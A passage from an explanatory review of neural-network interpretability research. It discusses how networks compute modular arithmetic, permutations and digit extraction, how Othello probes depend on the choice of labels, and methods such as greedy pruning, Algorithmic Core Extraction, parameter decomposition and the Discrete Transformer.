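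Swaroop leaves the explanation to future work, but the algebra of the cosine solution suggests one. Tanh changes sign when its input does, just as $z^3$ does, so it can't produce the useful $\cos(A+B)$ term by itself. A bias inside the neuron can restore the term. A positive bias makes the term negative, so the output weights have to flip sign to compensate, while a negative bias requires no flip. This would account for the half-turns. It would also account for the failure, because Swaroop's method sets every bias to zero. In ReLU networks the learned biases were tiny, so deleting them did no harm. In a tanh network, deleting them would destroy the rule even though the network had learned it and had the expected waves.

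## Multiplication, permutations and Othello: when the assumed structure is wrong

The two importance scores selected neurons about equally well on addition, but not on multiplication modulo 113. There, accuracy on unseen pairs improved significantly when Liu and Lu selected neurons by strength, which assumes nothing about waves, but not noticeably when they selected them by periodicity. They explain that multiplication lacks the periodic patterns that matter for addition, but this is true only when the numbers are in their usual order.

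### Putting the numbers in the right order

For every prime modulus, there is at least one number whose powers run through all the remainders except zero. Mathematicians call it a *generator*. Modulo 7, the number 3 is a generator:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent is the *discrete logarithm* of the number below it. Multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents, so the table lets us multiply by adding. For example, 2 × 6 is 12, which leaves 5 after division by 7. The logarithms of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add to 5, and the number with logarithm 5 is 5. The exponents wrap around at 6 rather than 7, because the sixth power of 3 leaves 1, where the sequence began. So 4 × 5 has the logarithm 4 + 5 = 9, which wraps to 3, and the answer is 6.

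Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers renamed, and multiplication modulo 113 is addition modulo 112. Only zero needs separate treatment, because it has no logarithm.

A network can therefore use the cosine solution for multiplication too, but its weights look like waves only when the numbers are in order of their exponents. Suppose a neuron's weights for 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 form one smooth wave: 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. In numerical order, the same weights are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1. If the weight for zero is 0, a Fourier transform of this list contains all three frequencies available modulo 7, with heights of 0.29, 0.46 and 0.75.

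The scattering is much worse modulo 113. No ordinary frequency can hold more than 1/28 of the squared strength of such a wave, by a classical result in number theory on Gauss sums. Frequency filtration in numerical order would therefore throw away at least 27/28 of the squared strength of a perfect multiplication neuron.

The same arithmetic explains why the periodicity score failed. A perfect wave has an inverse participation ratio of 0.50 in the right order, but typically only about 0.013 in numerical order. Random weights score about 0.018, so a perfect neuron looks slightly less periodic than noise. Neuron strength doesn't have this problem because it uses only the largest weight in each list, which shuffling doesn't change.

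Other researchers had also taken the wrong order for a different algorithm. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), found that Transformers trained on multiplication used all the ordinary frequencies equally, whereas addition needed only a few. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a small Transformer on multiplication modulo 113 and analysed it in both orders. The analysis covered the *embedding*, which is the table of weights that turns each number into a vector, and the 512 neurons:

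| | Numerical order | Discrete-log order |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding (Gini coefficient: 0 = even, 1 = concentrated) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies that stand out in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0% | 96.9% |

Nguyen used one order for all the neurons, fixed in advance by the arithmetic, and 496 of them became periodic together. This matters because an order chosen to suit a single neuron could make almost any weights look periodic, since sorting any list of weights gives a smooth curve. The choice of generator doesn't matter, because a different one only renumbers the frequencies. The same order also works outside neural networks. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), trained a different kind of learning algorithm on multiplication and division. After they reordered its feature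 matrices by discrete logarithm, the matrices contained blocks in which each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place. So the order seems to come from the task rather than from a peculiarity of Transformers.

Nobody appears to have published a test of Liu and Lu's filter in this order. Liu and Lu report no filtering on multiplication, and Nguyen trained networks on correct labels and did not try to remove any part of the networks. A simple experiment would be to set zero aside, reorder the weights, filter them and return them to their original order. The filter should work if noisy multiplication networks resemble noisy addition networks, but Nguyen found the periodic pattern in only about 80% of training runs, so some networks may have learned something else.

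As with Swaroop's tanh networks, a method can miss a rule that the network has learned. A researcher who didn't know that the task was multiplication would find the flat spectrum hard to interpret. It could mean that the network doesn't use waves, or that it uses them in an order nobody has thought of.

### Othello: black and white, or mine and theirs

A similar relabelling helped in a well-known case involving the board game Othello. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a Transformer on lists of Othello moves without ever showing it a board. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes did badly, so the researchers used non-linear ones, which can combine activations in more complicated ways. The need for non-linear probes suggested that the network represented the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg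 (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes could then read the board.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Write $c = 1$ for a black disc and $c = -1$ for a white one, and write $t = 1$ when black is about to move and $t = -1$ when white is. Then

$$m = c\,t$$

is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose the activations contain $m$ along some direction. A linear probe can read $m$ directly, but to get the colour it would have to compute $c = m\,t$, and a linear probe can only add. It would need a positive weight on $m$ when black is about to move and a negative weight when white is. Over a balanced set of positions, these cancel and the best weight is close to zero. Giving the probe $t$ as well doesn't help, because adding $t$ is not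 the same as multiplying by it. A non-linear probe can do the multiplication, so it succeeds.

The new labels left the network unchanged, and they contain the same information as the old ones for anyone who knows whose turn it is. They only moved one multiplication out of the probe. This is a reason to be cautious about powerful probes. They are less sensitive to a poor choice of labels, but some of what they find may be computed by the probe rather than the network. The non-linear probes showed that the board could be recovered from the activations, but they were a poor guide to how the network represented it.

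In hindsight, the rules of Othello suggest the better labels. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. Both players follow this same rule if the discs are labelled mine and theirs, but labelling them black and white requires two mirror-image rules. The network's task is therefore simpler in terms of mine and theirs, even though the original black and white labels were accurate and are the ones most people would use to describe a board.

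### Permutations: multiplying matrices or comparing positions

Changing the labels resolved both of these cases. A dispute about permutations has been harder to resolve because two explanations fit much of the same evidence. The network receives two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, of five objects and must output $ab$, the rearrangement that results from doing $b$ first and then $a$. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 possible inputs. Unlike in addition, the order matters. The rearrangements form a *group*, roughly a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The numbers under modular addition form another group.

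Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve such tasks by multiplying matrices. A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every element $a$, in such a way that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

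$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the matrix is the identity, which is the case when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a plane and the score becomes $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/n)$, where $n$ is the modulus and $k$ the frequency. The cosine solution is thus a special case.

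Chughtai and colleagues had substantial evidence. In one network trained on rearrangements of five objects, the traces of just two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. These were the *sign* representation, a single number that records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the *standard* representation, made of 4 × 4 matrices. The input weights used only 17 of the 120 dimensions available, exactly the number that the two representations require (1 for sign and 16 for standard). When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activations that corresponded to $\rho(ab)$ in the standard representation, the loss (the measure of error used in training) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that their theory counted as noise did not hurt performance and sometimes improved it.

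Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that a neuron's input weights often took only a few distinct values across the 120 rearrangements. The rearrangements that shared a value formed a *coset*, such as the set of all rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5.

In their account, a neuron helps answer a question such as "does $ab$ move object 1 to place 5?" Suppose $b$ moves object 1 to place $m$, and $a$ moves whatever is in place $n$ to place 5. The answer is yes exactly when $m = n$. The neuron can check this by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracting the value of $n$ from the value of $m$. The result is zero when $m = n$. If $m = 2$ and $n = 4$, it is $2 - (-2) = 4$ and the neuron becomes active. If $m = 4$ and $n = 2$, the result is −4,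 which ReLU turns into zero, so the output is the same as for a match. A second neuron with opposite signs is active in those cases. There are 25 such questions, one for each combination of object and final place, and together the answers identify every rearrangement.

The mechanisms in these two accounts can produce the same output scores. If $\rho$ maps each permutation to the 5 × 5 matrix that shuffles five coordinates accordingly, the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$ is the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place. The standard representation gives that number minus one. A network that compares positions and counts the matches therefore produces the traces without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues make this point about the output scores and prove a similar result for other cosets. The strong correlation with traces doesn't show which account is correct.

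Some of their own interventions also fail to distinguish their account from matrix multiplication. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed the signs of both sets of input weights, and fell to zero when they reversed only one. Their account predicts this, but so does matrix multiplication, since $(-A)(-B) = AB$ while $(-A)B = -AB$. Swapping the left and right input weights cut accuracy to 1%, which is also roughly what we would expect if the network multiplied its matrices in the wrong order.

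Stronger evidence comes from individual neurons. For each neuron in 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six, Stander and colleagues searched every subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one) for cosets that matched the neuron's values. Over 99.2% of neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and in the vast majority the values within each coset were almost constant. The matrix account doesn't predict this. The output weights of neurons tuned to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was about zero for neurons tuned to different but closely related subgroups, even though such subgroups often share a representation. The networks therefore seem to group neurons by coset more than by representation. Apart from the simple sign case, Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplied matrices.

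They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell further, as it should if pairs of neurons with opposite signs had been approximating an absolute value. This confirms a prediction of the coset explanation, but it isn't clear evidence against the matrix explanation, because Chughtai and colleagues had worked out only the one-dimensional case of how ReLU neurons multiply.

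### Reconciling the two accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. In the standard representation, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each object. Every matrix in the representation just shuffles these five vectors among themselves. For a group of four objects, the vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron uses a pair of vectors from such a set, $p$ and $q$, along with a direction $d$ that it shares with related neurons. Up to scale, its weights for the inputs $a$ and $b$ and the candidate $c$ are

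$$p^\top \rho(a)\,d, \qquad -d^\top \rho(b)\,q, \qquad -p^\top \rho(c)\,q$$

The matrices from the first account appear in all three formulas. But since the matrices only shuffle the five vectors, $p^\top\rho(a)$ has just five possible values, and so does the neuron's weight for $a$. The inputs that share a value form a coset. This is why one team saw representations and the other saw cosets. The network does not, however, first compute the full matrix product and then compare it with each candidate, so that part of the matrix account is wrong.

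Wu and colleagues also tested explanations more strictly, using a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong. Running all 14,400 inputs would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a good explanation has to save time and still give a guarantee close to the true figure. With their explanation, the program ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on five objects. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone.

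This strongly supports the combined account for the networks with a high guarantee. For the other 55%, the lower guarantee could mean that the network does something different, or only that the program's estimate of the errors was too high.

All three teams knew the exact task and the relevant mathematics, which put them in a far better position than someone studying a language model. Chughtai and colleagues still settled on an account that was partly wrong. Knowing that the solution would involve group theory narrowed the search but didn't single out one mechanism. The clue that led to cosets was that the weights took only a few values. Noticing this took only a simple histogram and no group theory, but explaining what the values meant did require group theory.

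### Clock and pizza

Even for modular addition, researchers have described two mechanisms, called the *clock* and the *pizza*. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trace the clock to Nanda and colleagues (2023) and the pizza to Zhong and colleagues (2023). Both mechanisms begin by placing the two numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. They differ in what the Transformer then computes in its *attention* layer, where one position in the input sequence takes in information from others.

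The clock adds the angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 plus 6 is 16, which is the point at 4 o'clock.

The pizza averages the two points instead. Halfway between 10 and 6 is the direction of 8 o'clock. Halfway between 1 and 3, which also add to 4, is the direction of 2 o'clock. These directions are exactly opposite, so every pair that adds to 4 gives a point on the line through 2 and 8, and the network can work out the sum from the line. The trouble is that the average of two opposite points, such as 5 and 11, is the centre of the circle, which lies on every such line. For a modulus $p$ and frequency 1, the distance of the average from the centre is

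$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi(a-b)}{p}\right|$$

so the pizza has a weak signal whenever $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. It needs other frequencies, which place the numbers differently around the circle, to cover those cases.

The clock and pizza mechanisms imply different values inside the network. Zhong and colleagues found that training settings affected which one appeared, and that both could exist in the same network. Someone who assumed the clock mechanism and did not check for others could easily miss the pizza mechanism.

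McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of a single algorithm, which they call the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*. The original theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 5 leaves 1 when divided by 2 and leaves 2 when divided by 3, it must be 5. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number is in both cosets. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but a wave can still narrow the answer to a set of numbers near its peak. A wave of another frequency gives a different set, and the correct answer is the number that best fits all the sets.

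McCracken and colleagues also prove that a few frequencies are enough to separate the correct answer from the wrong ones. If a network adds up $m$ cosine waves with random frequencies, the correct answer scores $m$. For $n = 113$, their bound implies that six frequencies give at least a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores more than 0.6 below the correct one. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of $n$. This fits their experiments on networks with trained embeddings or several layers. But networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding learn all the available frequencies, and they say they don't know why.

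To test the common description, they fitted each first-layer neuron in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks with one wave in $a$ and one in $b$ of the same frequency. Across many training settings, replacing the neurons with the fitted waves didn't reduce accuracy. In the later layers of Transformers, they also had to include waves in $a+b$.

There is therefore good evidence that all these networks start from the same kind of neuron. Whether that makes them one algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm should include. A description broad enough to cover both mechanisms doesn't specify which one a given network uses after its attention layer, and we need to know that to predict where the network's signal is weakest. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets, but they haven't tested groups between the extremes of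 modular addition and permutations.

### Values that can be read but aren't passed on

In these disputes, researchers disagreed about which description was right. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, had a single obvious candidate. They trained Transformers to convert a number $N$ into base $B$ and report one digit. The digit's position $D$ counts from the right, starting at zero. The formula is

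$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digits 15 and 15. To find digit 1, the formula divides 255 by 16 to get 15.94, rounds down to 15 and takes the remainder modulo 16, which is 15. Three networks with ten layers averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that they hadn't seen.

The formula suggests computing $B^D$, then dividing $N$ by it, rounding down and taking the remainder. Linear probes found all of these values. At the prompt position containing $D$, a probe accounted for practically all the variance in $B^D$ and 96% of the variance in both the exact and the rounded quotient. The final answer appeared late in the network, at the output positions, where a probe accounted for 94% of its variance. A direct fit to $N$, $B$ and $D$ accounted for only 25% to 50% of the variance in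 the same values. These results are consistent with the network following the formula step by step.

The first reason for doubt was that probes could already recover much of the intermediate values from untrained control networks, in some cases nearly as well as from trained ones. For the quotients at the $D$ position, training closed at most about a third of the remaining gap.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the $D$ position. They ran the network on one prompt, but replaced what the output positions read from the $D$ position with the information from a second prompt. Suppose the first prompt asks for digit 1 of 255 in base 16, and the second for digit 1 of 100 in base 16. The quotients, rounded down, are 15 and 6. If the output positions read the quotient from the $D$ position, the replacement should push the answer towards 6.

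In their tests, when the second prompt differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the networks gave their original answer every time. When it differed only in $D$, they gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. So the output positions use the value of $D$ itself from this position and make no detectable use of $B^D$ or either quotient there, even though a probe can read all three.

The effects of blocking the connection at different depths fit this result. When Darade and Thorat blocked it in layers 4 to 9, accuracy stayed at 99.75%. Accuracy fell to 73% when they blocked it in only the first two layers, and to 32% when they blocked it in every layer. The output positions mostly read $D$ early, and the quotient is easiest to decode slightly later.

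A more general-purpose method then gave a better picture of the network than the formula had. Darade and Thorat blocked attention connections one at a time and kept those whose removal reduced accuracy on validation examples. This search used correct answers but not the formula's intermediate values. The connections it kept, about a fifth of the total, were enough for 93.4% accuracy. They carried $N$, $B$ and $D$ to the output positions along mostly separate routes, and 17 of the 18 routes found were the same in all three networks. The search shows where the information goes but not how the output positions use it. They may still divide $N$ by $B^D$, or they may reach the answer in a way that doesn't resemble the formula.

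## Methods that look for subspaces and programs without knowing the task

Darade and Thorat mapped a network's connections by blocking them one at a time and measuring the damage. The same idea works on neurons, and it can find far smaller working networks than ranking by weight.

### Greedy and magnitude pruning

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of pruning networks that had learned addition modulo 31. *Magnitude pruning* deletes the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first. *Greedy pruning* tests the removal of each remaining neuron, deletes the one whose removal raises the training error least, then repeats the test on the rest.

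The comparison covers two kinds of network. In ordinary training, weight decay shrinks the neurons that receive weak gradients, so part of the layer ends up doing most of the work. For the second kind, Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients during training to give every neuron one of equal size, which kept almost the whole layer in use. Both kinds learned the Fourier solution. With 2,048 neurons in the layer, both also answered 99.8% of unseen pairs correctly before pruning. The table gives the average number of neurons left when accuracy was about to fall below 95%:

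| Training | Greedy pruning | Magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73 | 143 |
| Equal gradients | 171 | 1,692 |

Magnitude pruning does badly on the spread-out network because the neurons have nearly equal weights, so their ranking is close to arbitrary. Greedy pruning measures how each removal changes the output and measures again after every deletion, which matters when neurons depend on one another.

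For example, suppose four neurons each add 1 to the score of the right answer, but also add the unwanted terms $+p$, $-p$, $+q$ and $-q$ respectively. The unwanted terms cancel, so the total is 4. All four neurons have weights of the same size, so magnitude pruning might delete the first and third, leaving $2 - p - q$. Greedy pruning might also start with the first, leaving $3 - p$, but it then deletes the second because that removes the $-p$, leaving 2. The cosine solution for modular addition relies on this kind of cancellation.

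Liu and Lu ranked their neurons only once, so a greedy search might have found better subsets in their noisy networks. But the search would need correct labels. If 80% of the training labels are wrong, a search that keeps training error low will keep the neurons that memorised the wrong labels. It could also only keep or delete whole neurons. And it is slow, since pruning a layer of 2,048 neurons this way takes about two million evaluations of the network.

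The size of the pruned network is a poor guide to the task. Sager and colleagues also trained networks in which each neuron's output was multiplied by a learned scaling factor that weight decay could shrink. Greedy pruning reduced these networks to 18 neurons on average, though they computed the same sum with the same Fourier algorithm. Pruning does not reveal the algorithm either; they recognised it because earlier work had shown which waves to look for.

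### Algorithmic Core Extraction

A method that looks for directions can separate quantities that share neurons. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, proposes one called Algorithmic Core Extraction, or ACE. It looks for the few directions in a layer's activations that vary from input to input and also affect the output:

1. Run the network on $N$ inputs, record the layer's $D$ activations each time and subtract their averages. This gives a table $H$ with $N$ rows and $D$ columns.
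2. Choose the outputs that matter for the task, and compute the slope of each one with respect to each activation on every input. Stack the slopes into a second table, $J$.
3. Multiply the tables and apply a singular value decomposition, which splits the product into patterns ordered by strength:

$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$$

4. Keep the $r$ strongest patterns, $U_r$, and convert them back into directions in activation space. The space spanned by the columns of $H^\top U_r$ is the *core*.

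Two interventions then test the core using $P$, the projection onto it. The first replaces the activations $h$ with $Ph$, which keeps only the core. The core is *sufficient* if the network still performs the task. The second replaces $h$ with $h - Ph$, which removes the core. The core is *necessary* if performance then falls to about chance.

Schiffman began with a task whose answer is known. Three small Transformers learned to predict a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The chain has four states arranged in a circle. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next one around the circle, so no predictor can be right more than 75% of the time.

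ACE found a three-dimensional core in each network's 64-dimensional activations. The cores alone matched the full networks' accuracy of 74.8%. Removing the core reduced accuracy to between 24% and 26%, about the 25% expected from guessing. A three-dimensional core is also expected because the prediction depends only on the present state, and the points for the four states, minus their average, span at most three dimensions.

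Schiffman then fitted a linear map from the core's position at one step to its position at the next. The map's eigenvalues describe how it rotates and shrinks space, and they don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Every Markov chain has an eigenvalue of 1, and this chain's others are $0.75 \pm 0.25i$ and $0.5$. The maps from the three networks had eigenvalues of $0.75 \pm 0.25i$ and a third between 0.48 and 0.51. The method recovered the chain's eigenvalues without being given a description of the chain, even though the networks had very different weights.

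Principal component analysis did just as well here and found nearly the same core, although it ignores how the activations affect the output. A small network trained on one simple process has little else to represent. Random three-dimensional subspaces failed both tests.

### Rotations in modular addition

The next networks learned addition modulo 53 from half of all pairs. Their cores passed both tests only once the networks grokked, at about epoch 800. To find out what a core computed, Schiffman averaged its activations over all the test pairs with the same answer, then fitted a single linear map from the average for each answer $c$ to the average for $c + 1$. Before grokking, the map's eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle. At grokking they moved onto the circle, which means the map had become a set of rotations.

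This is the Fourier solution again, found without assuming waves. It is better evidence for general-purpose extraction than anything in Liu and Lu's comparison, which included no method that searches for directions.

Schiffman's interpretation of the core uses some knowledge of the task that the search for the core does not. Someone has to group the activations by answer and choose adding 1 as the step to examine. For multiplication, the corresponding step would be multiplying by a generator, as in the discrete-log order.

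The map also becomes less informative as the core grows. With weight decay, the cores expanded from about 15 dimensions to about 50 over 20,000 epochs. The 53 averages span at most 52 dimensions once centred. If they fill nearly all of these, some linear map will fit almost any circular ordering of the answers, and its eigenvalues will lie near the unit circle whatever the network computes. Schiffman tests the fit on held-out steps but counts the rotations using maps fitted to every step. The rotations are therefore convincing at grokking but less so at the end, when the count approaches the maximum of 26. Repeating the fit with the answers in a scrambled order would show how many of the rotations are meaningful.

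Schiffman attributes the growth to weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the weights. One frequency of strength 1 has a squared size of 1, while two of strength ½ have a combined squared size of ½, so a network lowers the penalty by spreading the same computation over every available frequency. This may also be why Liu and Lu found all 56 frequencies at similar strength. The core stayed compact when Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking.

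The two tests give different counts because of redundancy. At epoch 2,000, the ten strongest directions were enough to perform the task, but Schiffman had to remove 18 to break it. When directions from the same space were added or removed in random order, it took 44 to perform the task and 49 to break it, so ACE had evidently put them in a useful order.

### Cores in language models

ACE also works on networks that were not trained for a single task. Schiffman applied it to six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, first to study how they choose between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The key to the cabinets". For the output, Schiffman chose the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was".

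In every model, the core was a single direction. The scores below are the probability that a plural subject produces a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular subject does, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal:

| Intervention | Range over six models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81–0.93 |
| Keep only the core | 0.92–0.997 |
| Remove the core | 0.10–0.24 |
| Reverse the core | 0.02–0.09 |

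With only the core kept, the models scored higher than the originals, much as filtering improved Liu and Lu's networks. With the core removed, they scored below chance, probably because each prompt contained a second noun of the opposite grammatical number, which could then decide the verb. Reversing the direction during text generation also produced errors with other verbs, such as "artificial intelligence have", so the direction encodes grammatical number and not just a preference among four words.

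The second task takes more than one step. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". A core at the last word was sufficient, but removing it did little harm. Schiffman then looked for a pair of cores, one at the repeated name and one at the last word. The pairs had 16 to 143 dimensions in total, at most 4.8% of the width of the model's layers. On new sentences with new names, keeping only the pair preserved the behaviour almost perfectly, with scores above 0.99. Removing it lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.69.

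Principal component analysis did worse this time. On prompts from an earlier study, removing the cores from three GPT-2 models lowered the scores to between 0.52 and 0.55, while removing the same number of principal components left them between 0.70 and 0.92. In a model that does many things, the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the ones this task uses.

A linear map fitted to ordinary activations also predicted the effect at the last word when Schiffman swapped the core at the repeated name, accounting for 61% to 87% of the change. Maps taken from other models accounted for 60% on average, compared with 77% for a model's own map. The models come from four families, so the shared structure is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

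These experiments required more knowledge of the task than the toy ones did. For verbs, Schiffman had to know that the variable was grammatical number and which words would reveal it. For names, the extraction used pairs of prompts that differed only in which name appeared twice, which isolates a variable the experimenter already has in mind. Schiffman acknowledges that extracting cores from models with many functions "is hypothesis-driven". The hypothesis is about which variable to look for, not how the model computes it, so it is a much weaker prior than a full candidate algorithm. But because ACE needs such a hypothesis, it can't be used to list what a language model has learned.

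### What a core contains when the network is wrong

All these networks performed their tasks well. The earlier two-neuron network, with $h_1 = s + n$, $h_2 = s - n$ and output $2s + n$, shows what could happen in one that has also memorised errors. The slopes are 1.5 and 0.5 on every input. If $s$ and $n$ vary independently by the same amount, ACE selects the direction $(3, 1)$. Along that direction, the activations give

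$$3h_1 + h_2 = 4s + 2n$$

which is exactly twice the output. Keeping this direction preserves the output perfectly, and removing it reduces the output to zero. The core passes both tests, yet it contains the rule and the noise in the same proportions as before.

The reason is that ACE looks for whatever produces the chosen output, and here that output is partly wrong. A target that depended only on $s$ would fix this, but choosing one requires correct labels or knowledge of the rule. A larger network has many outputs, and its memorised errors might fall into weaker directions that ACE would discard. It is unknown whether this happens in Liu and Lu's networks, because Schiffman did not train with wrong labels.

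### Splitting the weights

Activations show what a network represents on particular inputs, while the weights contain the operations themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced *stochastic parameter decomposition* in 2025 to divide the weights into separate mechanisms. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes its result along another, $u_c$. Small auxiliary networks estimate how much each piece matters for a given input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between its estimated importance and 1. This leaves a piece intact if its importance is 1 and may remove it almost entirely if its importance is 0.

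The objective requires the pieces to add up to the original weights, the network to give nearly the same output whatever random numbers are drawn, and the total importance to be as small as possible. Together these requirements favor a division in which each input needs only a few pieces. The method needs inputs but no labels or task description.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the decomposition on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network compresses five inputs, which are rarely active together, into two hidden neurons and then reconstructs them. Each input has its own direction across the two neurons rather than its own neuron, and the decomposition recovered a separate piece for each input. Scoring individual neurons can't separate the inputs this way, so the result is a success for a method that assumes only simplicity and sparsity.

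However, the toy inputs satisfy the sparsity assumption by design. In modular addition, the network uses every frequency it has learned for every pair of numbers, so there is no obvious reason why a penalty on the number of pieces used per input would separate those frequencies from each other or from memorised errors.

### The Discrete Transformer: a network designed to be read

Another approach is to choose a network whose solution will be easy to extract. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed the Discrete Transformer for this purpose in *Weights to Code*. An ordinary Transformer mixes its intermediate results in one long vector. The Discrete Transformer keeps them as a list of separate numbers, and each step appends new numbers without changing the old ones.

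Only two kinds of component can add to the list. An attention head copies one number from the current or an earlier position in the sequence. A small sub-network, which Zhang and colleagues call a sub-MLP, computes a new number from two already in the list. At first each component reads a blend of many numbers, but training gradually forces it to read specific ones.

The procedure then extracts a program in three stages. First, it tests whether each attention head always attends a fixed number of positions back or selects the largest or smallest value in a recent window. Second, it uses *symbolic regression* to search for a short formula that matches each sub-network's inputs and outputs. Finally, it works backwards from the output, replacing each component with a copying rule or formula.

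One network learned whether the last two bits of a sequence differ. Its extracted program computed

$$V_3 = 3.57\,(x_{t-1} - 0.41)(x_t - 0.41) - 0.61$$

and then a weighted sum of $V_3$ and the two bits. Apart from rounding, this simplifies to

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Nobody supplied this formula.

The benchmark had 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and the extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of them, including running sums, the larger of two numbers, addition modulo 3 and simulations of gravity and a spring. On the other four, accuracy was 99% for binary addition, 98% for balanced parentheses, 67% for division by 3 and 2% for the motion of a particle in a magnetic field. On five further tasks with continuous values, such as a damped oscillator, the typical error was below 0.01.

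MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, was perfect on 21 of the same 24 tasks but can't handle continuous values. Zhang and colleagues also left out tasks whose rules their symbolic regression could not express, such as recognising palindromes, so the success rate applies to problems that suit the method.

Success depended sharply on having enough components. In networks with one layer, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of heads and sub-networks and trained each design three times:

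| Task | Designs that failed every time | Smallest design that succeeded every time |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the last two numbers | No heads | 1 head, no sub-networks |
| Whether the last two bits differ | 1 or 2 heads, no sub-networks | 1 head, 1 sub-network |
| Spring | 1 head, with up to 2 sub-networks | 2 heads, no sub-networks |

The thresholds follow from the rules. Adding two numbers requires one copy of the previous number, and the output layer can do the addition. Comparing bits also requires a multiplication, so it needs a sub-network. The spring follows $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$, so it needs two earlier values and two heads.

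Larger networks also succeeded on these tasks, but their programs contained redundant steps. A network with four layers, four heads and four sub-networks per layer produced a 96-line spring program, which a penalty on the output weights cut to 34 lines. A researcher therefore doesn't need to know the exact network size in advance, as long as the network has enough of the right parts.

The structural prior is in the architecture, whose designers assumed that a solution consists of copying values and applying short formulas to a few numbers at a time. This assumption can fail even on simple rules. A small network could not learn the parity of three bits until its sub-networks took three inputs instead of two. Zhang and colleagues had to add a new kind of attention pattern to their list of hypotheses to extract a program that looks up a value by its key.

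The architecture can also determine which program is extracted. When Zhang and colleagues prevented the spring network from using the two most recent outputs, it learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$, a different formula that gives the same results. The extracted program faithfully describes the Discrete Transformer, but an ordinary Transformer trained on the same data may work differently. The method also can't be applied to an ordinary Transformer that has already been trained.

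### Language models as translators

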